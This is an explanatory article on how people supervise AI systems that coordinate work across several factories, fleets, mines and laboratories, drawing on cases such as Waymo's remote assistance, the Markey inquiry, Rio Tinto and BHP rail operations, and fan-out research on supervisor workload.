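# Human supervision of AI systems that coordinate many physical sites at once

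## What does it mean for one AI system to run many sites?

An AI system runs many sites when it plans or directs physical work in several separate places at once. These sites may be factories, warehouses, laboratories, test ranges, fleets of vehicles or crews of workers. Central planning of this kind is far older than AI. Large manufacturers have long used departments, and later software, to decide which plant makes what and when. Newer software drafts the plan itself, revises it within minutes and in some places carries out parts of it. Human supervision here means whatever people do to keep such a system serving their purposes, from approving a plan beforehand to stopping the machines halfway through.

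Few organisations come close to the full description, so most of the evidence about supervision comes from cases that match only part of it, such as robotaxi fleets, remotely run plants, power grids and factories where AI advises the staff. How far the lessons from each case apply depends on what the AI decides there, and company announcements are often vague about this.

### An order passes through three plants

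Suppose a pump manufacturer owns three plants in three towns. Plant 1 machines the metal housings. Plant 2 needs those housings to assemble the pumps. Plant 3 makes hoses and needs nothing from the other two. A customer orders 600 pumps with hoses, due in twelve working days. A *coordinating system*, which is an AI system that plans or directs work at several sites, must schedule the order.

A manager enters the goal, with the quantity, the date and a few limits such as no night shifts. The coordinating system turns the goal into a plan. Plant 1 will make 60 housings a day from day 1 to day 10, and a lorry will carry them over each night. Plant 2 will assemble 60 pumps a day from day 3 to day 12. Plant 3 will schedule the hoses around its other work. Plant 1's head start gives Plant 2 a stock of 120 housings almost every morning of the run, so Plant 2 could keep working for two days if Plant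 1 stopped.

The coordinating system then sends the plan as instructions to the *site controller* at each plant, the local computer or software that turns "60 housings today" into machine actions, such as loading a milling program and setting the spindle speed. The *safety layer* is separate equipment that forces a machine into a safe state, whatever commands the other controls send. A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine or process can stay without causing harm. If someone opens the door of the milling machine, the spindle stops, and the coordinating system cannot restart it while the door stays open. Each site sends back *telemetry*, the measurements and images that show remote supervisors how the work is going. The coordinating system compares the telemetry with the plan and revises the plan where the two differ.

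People can intervene at several points in this chain. The manager can hold the plan back until she has read it. The production manager at Plant 2 can refuse the day's instruction. *Site staff*, the people physically present where the work happens, can press a stop button, and they may notice a burning smell that no sensor detects. A *remote supervisor*, who watches or assists from elsewhere, usually an operations centre, can follow the telemetry and interrupt. An arrangement has a *human in the loop* when an action waits for a person's approval. It has a *human on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

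Both arrangements can apply to the same order. Suppose the manager approved the plan before day 1, and on day 5 a worn tool slows Plant 1 to 45 housings a day, so the order needs a new plan. If the revision goes back to the manager, she is still in the loop. If it goes straight to the plants, she was in the loop for the first plan but is, at best, on the loop for every plan after it. Factories replan often, so knowing that a person approves the plan is of little use without also knowing which plans she approves and how often.

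### Four degrees of authority

The worn tool example is also a convenient test of how much a coordinating system is allowed to do by itself. Four degrees of autonomy are enough for most purposes.

| Degree of authority | What the system does when Plant 1 slows down | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | Shows that Plant 1 is 15 housings a day short and that Plant 2's stock will run down | Find a remedy and order it |
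| It recommends | Proposes a Saturday shift at Plant 1, with the cost and the new delivery date | Choose, and give the order |
| It acts within limits | Moves start times at Plant 2 by up to two hours; passes anything larger to a manager | Set the limits, watch, deal with the exceptions |
| It sets the plan | Reassigns work at all three plants and sends out the new instructions | Set the goal, and overrule the plan if they object in time |

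A plan that needs a signature before it takes effect belongs to the second degree, even if it is detailed and people rarely change it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of AI systems that act on the world, uses a similar scale that runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the state of things. Factories also need a level below recommendation, because much industrial AI only tells people what is happening.

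In their review, Zhu and Cai also treat what they study as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the AI model, and H is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, credentials and approval steps. E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the person or institution that delegates authority to it. On this account, the degree of authority depends on H and U. The pump manufacturer could move its coordinating system from the second degree to the fourth by deleting one approval step from the harness, without changing the model. Companies may be tempted to do this as models improve, but they can also give a weak model broad credentials or a capable model no authority at all.

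Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button doesn't prove that a person has effective control. *Meaningful control* requires the person to have the knowledge, authority, time and ability to change what the system does, not just a button or their name on a form. The four degrees describe what the AI may do, but not whether the people in the right-hand column could do their part when something goes wrong.

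### What the AI decides in real cases

GE Appliances, an American manufacturer owned by the Chinese group Haier, uses one system across many plants, as in the three-plant example, but gives it little of the same authority. Its data platform, Brilliant Factory, shows live data from nine major plants, down to individual workstations. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (September 2026) reports that the vice president of manufacturing, Bill Good, can see from headquarters in Louisville, Kentucky, which machines are down and why, and how much the scrapped parts are costing. Plant managers can start the day with AI-generated reports on where problems lie and how to solve them. If a motor runs hot, the AI flags it and the plant can schedule a repair. In all of these uses, the system only reports and recommends. AI also forecasts demand, and staff use the forecasts to make late decisions about what to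 produce in a given week. In NPR's account, headquarters still contacts plants through Good's phone calls, though he now asks plant managers why the day is going so badly rather than how it is going.

One function at the company's Roper plant in Georgia goes further. When a camera detects a fault, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music to call people over. Good puts the cost of halting a single assembly line at $300 to $500 a minute, so the system has real authority, but only over part of one line in one building.

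Some trade coverage made the arrangement sound much grander. PYMNTS's *800 AI Agents Now Run GE Appliances’ Factory Floor* makes the bold claim in its headline, but the article describes employees who can review a full shift's data in minutes instead of hours. Assembly Magazine lists shift summaries, conversational queries of production data, and live monitoring of yields and equipment. Tarre (2026), in *GE Appliances rolls out 800 AI agents across operations*, adds that the agents, which are software tools built on an AI model, review logistics issues and manage communications with suppliers. The supplier messages are the borderline case, because an agent that sends one has acted on the world. Which degree that is depends on whether an employee approves the message first. The number of agents does not measure their authority, because even 800 programs that summarise shifts are only reporting.

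At the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, the AI comes closer to making the plan, but for only one plant. In January 2026 Siemens and the chip company NVIDIA announced that they would build the world's first "fully AI-driven" manufacturing sites, with Erlangen as the first blueprint. An "AI Brain" would analyse a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the factory, test improvements in it, and turn the successful ones into changes on the shop floor. In October Siemens presented what the two companies had built so far. Planners used to weigh capacity, materials and delivery dates from experience. Now, when new orders arrive, an AI agent generates several production scenarios and shows planners how each would affect chosen performance measures. A digital twin of the whole factory then checks the proposals before implementation. Siemens claims savings of up to 20 per cent.

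Siemens' description implies that the planners choose, and press reports state it outright. *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatisieren*, a news agency report on cash.ch, says that a person makes the final decision on how to carry out the production plan, in dialogue with the AI agents. In *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision stays with a person"), written for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Alexander Levi calls the fully autonomous factory a goal still to be reached. Siemens' partnership page, *Bringing AI to the physical world*, is consistent with both, since it lists optimisation "without human intervention" among the partners' goals. So the planning agent at Erlangen makes recommendations, and the planners decide. Both press reports rely on what the companies presented, though, so they confirm only the stated arrangement. A figure for how often the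 planners reject the agent's first choice would be better evidence of who decides in practice.

Amazon's announcement of its DeepFleet model comes closest to describing one AI that runs many sites. In 2025 Amazon said the model would coordinate robots across its fulfilment network, where they work at more than 300 facilities, and improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The technical paper from Amazon Robotics, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes something narrower. The researchers trained four model designs on data from warehouses worldwide, but each design predicts how robots will move on a given warehouse floor. In the test, the models forecast 60 seconds ahead on seven floors excluded from the training data. The best design overall came within 3.4 per cent of the true share of time that robots lose to one another's traffic. This is a good forecast, but it does not show that the model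 would cut travel time by 10 per cent. The paper treats rerouting and rescheduling as applications to build on top of the forecasts.

Amazon's Joey Durham claimed more in the same month, writing in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (2025) that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks to robots and steer them around congestion, though his team still had a lot to figure out. By his account, DeepFleet contributes to action, but only by helping decide which robot fetches which shelf and by what route. A system coordinating three plants would have to shift orders from one building to another, which is a different task.

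Fortune (2025), rather than Amazon itself, exaggerated the role of a second Amazon system. It wrote that Project Eluna, an AI agent for warehouse managers, would "make decisions". Amazon says Eluna uses data from across one building to answer operators' questions with recommendations, for instance about where to move people to avoid a bottleneck. Amazon planned to pilot it at a single fulfilment centre in Tennessee.

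Chinese plants provide clearer examples of AI acting within limits, though each example concerns a single site. eWeek's *China Bets on AI and Robots to Protect Its Factory Edge* (2025), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes Midea's washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, where a "factory brain" of 14 software agents coordinates production tasks and decides how to correct defects. At the Conch Group's cement works in Wuhu, workers watch while an AI model adjusts production in real time, a plain example of a human on the loop. A deputy director told Chinese state media that control-room operators at a Baosteel factory in Shanghai now step in once every 30 minutes instead of every three. These figures come from interested parties.

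Automated laboratories are a more promising place to look for one AI running several sites. An experiment spread over several of them is structured like the pump order: a shared planner picks the next material to try, one laboratory makes the sample, and a second cannot measure it until it arrives. If the planner picks each new experiment and the instruments start without a researcher's approval, it sets the plan, at least for the length of the study. Zhu and Cai judge that self-driving laboratories have shown that such work is feasible under bounded conditions, but have not shown that it is reliable without attendance in open-ended ones. They list rare hazards and transfer to other instruments among the usual blind spots of controlled physical experiments, and a planner shared between laboratories would depend on such transfer. They also report that in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic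 previewed a common driver layer through which AI agents could find and operate different kinds of equipment. This would make it easier to connect one model to many laboratories, but would not show that the model should have the authority to use them.

A laboratory study is also a poor guide to how a factory would work. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential, if the laboratory system runs only procedures from an approved list and has interlocks to block unsafe actions. People can write such a list when the work involves a few known procedures. Three plants with customers, lorries and staff rosters would need a much longer list, and someone would have to keep it current.

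None of the publicly documented cases here has an AI system directing whole factories at several locations with no person approving its plans. GE Appliances has multiple sites, and Midea and Conch have given AI some authority to act, but none of these companies combines the two. This is limited evidence that no such system exists, because manufacturers have little reason to publish their internal approval rules, and the step from a recommended plan to an automatic one can be a change of settings that nobody outside the firm would notice. Siemens and Nvidia have said publicly that they want to go further, and forecasts of AI-run industry assume that many others will.

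### Distance, number and a shared decision-maker

Three properties make such a system harder to supervise than a single automated plant, and they can occur separately.

The first is distance. A remote supervisor can find out that a camera is pointing at the wrong conveyor, or that the floor is wet, only through the site's telemetry. The loud music at the Roper plant works because the people who hear it can run over and look. Someone in an operations centre two hundred kilometres away needs a working connection and a person on site who will answer. Distance alone is manageable, and companies ran plants remotely long before they used AI.

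Supervision gets harder as the number of sites grows. If one plant needs a person every 30 minutes, as in the Baosteel figure, three similar plants need one every ten minutes on average, and those calls can bunch together. A supervisor who is busy with Plant 1 is not watching Plant 3. The supervisor also has to remember the state of all three plants and, in the pump example, how the plants affect one another. There, stopping Plant 1 as a precaution also stops Plant 2 two days later, even though Plant 2 has no fault, so the stop looks less harmful on Plant 1's screen than it is.

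The related cases illustrate the third property, a shared decision-maker, the least. Suppose the coordinating system misreads the due date, schedules the pumps for day 21 instead of day 12, and therefore lowers the daily targets at all three plants. Every plant then meets its target, the machines run well within their limits, and the telemetry from each site looks healthy. Site staff see nothing wrong because the error is in the plan, and only a person who can compare the plan with the customer's order will find it. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for one fault or event that affects several sites together. Three separate planning offices might make more mistakes, but they would be unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

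Sites can share a decision-maker in two ways, which the DeepFleet case helps to distinguish. A coordinating system in the full sense uses one plan for all the sites, so a bad plan reaches all of them. If a company instead installs copies of one model at many sites, each copy can run without any information about the others, but a flaw from training can still appear wherever the same conditions arise. Dividing the work among several cooperating agents, as Midea does within its plant, may not prevent shared failures, since Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of multi-agent systems. A supervisor who sees the same odd behaviour at two plants should therefore check the system they share before looking for two local faults, and should not treat agreement from the system at a third plant as independent confirmation that all is well.

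## Who supervises the sites, and from where?

A company can station people at every site or watch all the sites from one operations centre, with or without mobile crews for machines that need physical help. Many companies mix these arrangements. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts a safety driver in every car in some cities and runs its cars without one in others.

The pump manufacturer could use any of them for its night shift. Suppose a machine at Plant 1 jams at 2 a.m.

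| | Staff at every plant | One operations centre | A centre with mobile crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | Staff see their own plant directly; nobody sees all three | Remote supervisors see all three plants, but only through telemetry | Supervisors see all three; the crew sees Plant 1 once it gets there |
| Who may override whom | Staff can stop their plant, whatever the plan requires | Supervisors can overrule the plan, but not the safety layer | As with a centre alone, until the crew takes over the local controls |
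| How the problem moves up | The shift leader clears the jam or wakes a manager | The site controller raises an alarm, and a supervisor deals with it or calls a specialist | The supervisor sends a crew if commands from the centre don't clear the jam |
| What happens if the connection fails | Staff carry on or stop, working from an old plan | The plant must reach a safe state by itself | The plant waits in a safe state until the crew arrives |

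Waymo's testing in Philadelphia puts a person at every site. According to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026), the company is not allowed to run cars there without a safety driver, who keeps their hands off the wheel but must be ready to grab it. The driver can stop a faulty car without a data connection or anyone's permission, but can do nothing about other Waymos with the same fault.

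An operations centre can see the pattern across sites, but each site then needs a way to stay safe when nobody answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, told US Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that a truck whose request gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Samuel Wempe of Motional, a robotaxi company with one assistance centre in Las Vegas, wrote to the same senator that if remote staff can't solve a problem, the car stays where it has stopped and the company may send nearby field staff.

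### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo has published more about its remote staff than its competitors have. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent to 43 cars. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Senator Markey that about half of the agents worked in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo served six US cities at the time. PhillyVoice reported that it served about 15 in October, so the fleet and the staff have probably grown.

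If each car counts as a site, its driving software is the site controller, and it starts every request for advice. When a situation is ambiguous, the software sends a request to a free agent who has passed the certification test for that kind of question. The car keeps making its own driving decisions while it waits. The agent looks at the scene and replies, usually within seconds, then returns to a general pool to wait for a request from any other car. McNamara writes that the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before an agent answers.

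Waymo's agents do not watch the fleet, so a car can get advice about a problem only if its software detects the problem. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that its remote staff do monitor its robotaxis, though they too give guidance only when a car requests it.

The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The software may reject their suggestions, mainly because the street can change while the agent is thinking. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Little of the delay in getting an agent's answer comes from the network. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad, whereas a person needs seconds to look and answer. This division of labour is sensible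 in principle, since the person may understand the scene better but the car has newer information.

Remote assistance failed in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

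The car's ability to reject advice was of little use here. Software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but in Austin it had requested a fact it was uncertain about, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. This ability is also not a safety layer, because by Waymo's account the same driving system requests and evaluates the advice, and a single misreading of the scene could affect both steps.

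Waymo has an *event response team* for more serious events, staffed by its most senior agents, all in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to riders and police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. The NTSB describes similar work after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

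The team also has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

If one centre fails, Waymo's system reassigns the work to another. A car that loses contact altogether should be able to drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. McNamara adds that a car should pull over after a collision even if no agent has confirmed it.

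Some objections to the overseas centres concern security rather than driving. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, told Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026) that few people had thought through the security risk of remote staff watching live footage of Washington. Waymo's spokesman replied that the car can refuse any guidance it assesses as unsafe. That is a fair answer to the fear of sabotage, but it does not address who sees the footage. McNamara's letter addresses this more directly, describing encrypted links, restricted accounts and a ban on personal devices in the operations rooms.

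### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked each company 14 questions about how often remote staff step in, where they work, what qualifications they hold, how long signals take to travel and how the company protects the remote connection. His office followed up by correspondence and published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

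All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo was the only one with remote staff abroad, and the only one where a substantial share of its remote staff had no US driving licence. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, which Aurora and Tesla did not. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff doubted this because of the Austin school bus incident.

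Waymo's refusals are the most useful finding. It withheld the number of requests, which McNamara argued is not material because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. But it also withheld a figure that would separate the requests that mattered from the rest, which Markey had asked for: the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's driving plan. Waymo also declined to provide its internal manuals, details of incidents in which remote assistance played a part, and its ratio of operators to vehicles. The last refusal is odd, since Waymo published both the 70 agents and the 3,000 vehicles on the day it sent the letter. Outsiders still can't work out how busy the agents are at the worst moments.

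Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. This suggests that its software has become better at getting around such obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, it's impossible to tell how much help the cars need overall.

Markey's findings on delay are weaker. His staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that no research or federal standard gives a limit for remote advice. They also ask whether the agent in the Austin case held a US licence and whether a slow connection contributed. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the wrong answer.

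The inquiry relied on what the companies chose to write, and Markey's office is an open critic of the industry. The one outside check on Waymo came in 2025, when the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance facilities and confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry consortium's guidance. That is better evidence than Waymo's word alone, though the industry wrote the standard that the auditors applied.

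### The case for advice over remote driving

The companies' best argument is that a remote driver has to react to a picture that is already out of date, and that a frozen picture at speed could be fatal. An adviser can be slow, or absent, if the car can keep itself safe in the meantime. Interiano adds that Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder cannot use one.

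Tesla disagrees in part. Its remote staff normally advise, but Karen Steakley of Tesla told Markey that they may drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla allows this because a stranded car may be in a bad place, and somebody would otherwise have to travel to it. Waymo's 2 mph tool seems to address the same problem, since advice doesn't help a car whose software can't find an acceptable way to move.

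Markey's staff also object that the promise to pull over when the connection fails depends on the car finding a safe place without guidance, possibly in the situation that made it request help.

The case for advice applies to factories only where the site controller can manage alone and stopping is safe. It is also harder to make when sites depend on each other. If a robotaxi rejects a suggestion, it may hold up the traffic around it, but other robotaxis can continue their trips. If Plant 1's site controller rejected one, Plant 2 would eventually stop too. Waymo's agents never face this problem because each request concerns one car. Their work therefore provides a lot of evidence about advising many separate machines from a distance, but very little about supervising a plan that connects them.

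### Iron-ore mines run from Perth

Rio Tinto's iron-ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia feed a railway, which feeds the ports. The company runs all of this from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south. According to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, the centre covers 17 mines, with more than 360 self-driving trucks, nearly 40 autonomous drills and a mostly autonomous railway. Staff there also control processing plants and port functions.

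The Perth centre needs far more people than Waymo's advice service because its staff run the operation continuously. It opened with 200 controllers and schedulers and more than 230 planning and support staff, according to AIST's *Rio Tinto Launches its Operations Centre* (2010). PACE Today's *The mine of the future is here* gives a total of over 500, and describes fibre-optic links to three ports, with extra fibre and satellite connections as backup. Both accounts are old, and neither gives the number on shift at once.

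The company's job notices show some of the division of authority. In one, Rio Tinto seeks a supervisor to lead up to 20 controllers, who "monitor, coordinate and optimise" the self-driving trucks and work closely with operations and maintenance teams at the mines. Another, *Fixed plant controller*, is for a controller of processing plants and lists managing operational risks and escalating issues where required. The trucks also stop by themselves when their sensors detect an obstacle. Job notices don't set out the full operating rules, though, and neither of these specifies who has the final say when staff in Perth want a truck to move and someone at the mine wants it to stay put.

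In May 2024, a driverless train on Rio Tinto's railway ran into the back of a stationary one. Mining Monthly's *Train rescue nearly ends in disaster for Rio Tinto* reports that the stationary train had broken down and the driverless one was on its way to help. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, and nobody was hurt. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*, citing the Australian Financial Review, says Rio Tinto then suspended a procedure called "on-site override" while the investigation continued. The name suggests that people at the track could set aside some central control. The suspension may have been a precaution, so it does not prove that the procedure caused the collision.

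An earlier accident on a neighbouring railway is much better documented. The train had a driver and no AI was involved, but the operator, BHP, also directed its trains and track crews from a remote centre in Perth. *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute.

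At 3.40 a.m. on 5 November 2018, a loaded ore train nearly 3 km long stopped on a downhill slope after a cable between two wagons disconnected and triggered the emergency brakes. The driver radioed the controller in Perth, who stopped traffic on the neighbouring track, told the driver to apply the wagons' handbrakes and called out a maintenance gang to help. The driver left the cab without moving a brake handle to its emergency position, which would have applied a second, air-operated brake along the train. The procedure relied heavily on the driver's memory and included few checks.

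At 4.22 the gang reported that it had arrived, but it had gone to the wrong train, an empty one that the controller had stopped on the next track as a precaution. The controller told the driver and the gang to talk to each other directly, but they made no radio contact, and the gang began putting handbrakes on the empty train. Staff in Perth learned of the mistake at 5.02. By then the loaded train had been rolling for more than 20 minutes, because its electronic brakes had released after an hour on battery power, as designed.

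The controllers expected first the automatic protection system and then an uphill stretch to stop the train. Neither did, and the train reached 162 km/h with nobody on board. The controllers in Perth told the drivers of trains ahead to stop and get clear. About 40 minutes after the runaway began, they set the track switches to derail the train. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and 2 km of track. Nobody was injured.

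The gang's mistake did not cause the runaway. BHP staff told investigators that even at the right train, the gang would not have had time to secure it before the brakes released. But for 40 minutes, staff in Perth had wrongly believed that a crew was working on the loaded train. The controller could see where trains were but relied on the crew to say which one it had reached. On the other hand, staff at the centre could see the whole line, so they could move other trains out of the way and choose where the runaway would end, which nobody beside the track could have done.

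BHP's rules required controllers to report a runaway train to a superintendent immediately. The rules did not ensure that anyone warned the neighbouring railways whose lines crossed BHP's, and nobody in Perth did. The agreements between the companies listed derailments and obstructions as events to report, but not uncontrolled trains. BHP later required drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab. It also required a named work-group supervisor to communicate directly with the driver.

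### Decisions without a clear owner

When every site has staff, it is usually clear who may stop one site but less clear who may stop all of them. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expansion* reports that Waymo suspended service in six cities in May 2026 after its cars drove through flooded streets. No safety driver could have made that decision, because each one sees only one flooded street. At the pump manufacturer, each production manager could refuse the day's instruction without having to decide what the other plants should do next. Someone above them has to be responsible for the common plan, including at night.

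Having a single operations centre does not settle who must notice a problem that no site has reported. Waymo's agents answer requests, and its software decides when to send one. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, neither it nor the agent is responsible for raising the alarm, and the company may learn of the mistake from a school district or the police. Responsibility is also unclear when an agent gives wrong advice. In Austin, the agent wrongly answered "No" to a factual question and the software then decided to drive, so both contributed to the decision. Waymo says its software is responsible for all driving decisions, but this understates how much the agent's answer affected what the car did.

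Mobile crews require a handover between the crew and the centre. Someone has to confirm that the crew is at the right machine and that the machine can't move, and then decide when the centre may restart it. BHP's controller, driver and gang each did only part of that first check. The pump manufacturer would have the same problem if its coordinating system sent a new instruction while the crew was still clearing the jam, because Plant 1 was idle and the order was late. The safety layer should keep the machine stopped if the crew has locked it out. But a person has to decide when to remove the lock, and neither the crew's supervisor nor the centre should be able to assume that the other has checked.

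## How many sites can one person supervise, and what if all need help at once?

The pump manufacturer has to know how many sites one remote supervisor can look after before it can staff an operations centre. Robotics researchers have a standard estimate called *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can run at the same time. It is easy to calculate but usually too high. It is also an estimate for ordinary conditions, and supervisors are most likely to be overwhelmed when many sites need help for the same reason.

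### The fan-out estimate

Suppose a machine works alone for 20 minutes before it needs a person, who then takes 2 minutes to sort it out. The 20 minutes are the machine's *neglect time* (NT) and the 2 minutes are the *interaction time* (IT). The machine goes through this cycle every 22 minutes, and in 22 minutes one person can fit in 11 interventions of 2 minutes each. One person can therefore look after 11 machines:

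machines per person = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 20/2 + 1 = 11

This only works with perfect timing. The machines must ask for help one after another, and the person must notice each request immediately and never take a break. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added *waiting time* (WT), the time a machine needs help but isn't getting any. (Cummings is the same researcher who later criticised Waymo's overseas centres.) With 2 minutes of waiting, the estimate falls from 11 to 6:

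machines per person = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 20 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 6

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed the problem. The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, which penalizes queues too heavily, since a person who keeps one machine waiting is usually helping another. It is also slightly circular, because the waiting time it uses depends on the number of machines. If 11 machines cause 2 minutes of waiting, 6 would cause less. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

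Both formulas also assume that the machines are alike and independent of each other, which is not true of factories. At the Baosteel plant in Shanghai, operators reportedly step in once every 30 minutes. If each intervention took 2 minutes, one person could supervise 16 such plants under the first formula. Nobody should staff a steelworks that way, because an operator has to know the plant's state before those 2 minutes are of any use.

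### What the early experiments measured

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy and fan-out as a measure of how much attention it demands. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea on simulated robots in 2004. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets in a maze, and each person had 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, and people kept about 1.5 of them moving on average. With robots that planned a short way ahead, the average rose to 5.1. For this same kind of robot, the average also varied with the maze and the display. It reached 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles, and fell to 4.0 in the original mazes when a smaller display forced people to scroll.

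Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. This gave much higher figures than in actual use, where people redirected the robots early, often because they didn't trust them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a new model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. In the paper's study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and people fell further short of the maximum fan-out as the gap grew between their estimates and the robots' actual ability.

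Suppose a machine can run unattended for 20 minutes, but its supervisor trusts it for only 6. She returns to it every 6 minutes and can look after 4 machines instead of 11. If she trusts it for 40 minutes and it has no alarm, it may stand idle for 20. A company that buys a more capable coordinating system therefore can't assume that each supervisor can take on more sites straight away, because supervisors must first learn how long they can safely leave the system alone.

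Cummings and Mitchell tested their own formula on 12 people, most of them with military training, who each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Each participant used one of four displays. The most basic was a table of text, the second was a timeline, and the third also recommended changes to the schedule. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which put a human on the loop.

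Problems that nobody had noticed caused most of the waiting, 63 per cent of it in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including all the waiting in the formula cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, with the smallest loss when the computer acted by itself. People who received recommendations struggled most, because they spent their time perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the comparison between displays is weak evidence, but it is a useful warning for factories such as Erlangen, where planners could easily spend the morning comparing the AI agent's scenarios.

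### Four cars at once, and twelve robots for two people

The fan-out formula leaves out the case where several machines need help at the same moment. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 23 people who had no experience of remote control. Participants were in charge of one to four simulated cars, which all reached road works and needed help at the same time. They had two minutes to get every car through.

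Missed requests, delays and workload all rose with the number of cars. On a 20-point scale, average workload went from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. The routes got only moderately worse, with cars straying about 25 per cent further from the middle of the lane, so the main effect was lost time. Workload also depended on how people gave help. It averaged 6.1 when they chose between routes the car suggested and 9.7 when they drew a route with the mouse, and drawing also left the most requests unresolved. Eye tracking showed that participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, and one asked for a display that would switch automatically to the most urgent car.

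The participants were beginners on a perfect connection, so four cars is not a limit for trained staff. The result supports Waymo's approach, in which agents answer questions or pick a route, because both take less effort than drawing one. It also suggests that a supervisor absorbed in Plant 1 may not look at the on-screen notice that Plant 3 is waiting.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested vibrating alerts in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated car or drone using screens, a vibrating vest or both, as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants reported better awareness with the vest than with screens alone, and no extra workload. They found the drone harder than the car, as threats could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight positions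 on the ground. However, participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which such ratings were more closely associated with confidence than with accurate knowledge. The results are a reason to try vibrating alarms in an operations centre, but they don't support giving each person more sites, because each participant watched only one vehicle at a time.

Real robots can also need more people than the formula implies. *HELP* (2026) describes a laboratory set-up in which two people supervise twelve robots. One takes over struggling robots remotely. The other stays on the floor to watch and reset the robots, and can call for a takeover with a portable keyboard. That makes six robots per person, but the two people split the job and one of them has to be in the room, so six is not a ratio for remote supervision alone.

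### Lost attention and lost skill

The drone sessions lasted half an hour, but a shift in an operations centre may last eight hours or more, with very little happening when all goes well. Such shifts require *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier research in which long routine monitoring made people's attention drift, until a sudden hazard demanded their full attention. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can become less aware when they have too much to do, and also when they have too little, because they become bored and complacent.

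A supervisor can therefore have too few sites as well as too many. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit to the first example reduces the number of machines from 11 to 7. Cummings and Mitchell give no corresponding lower limit.

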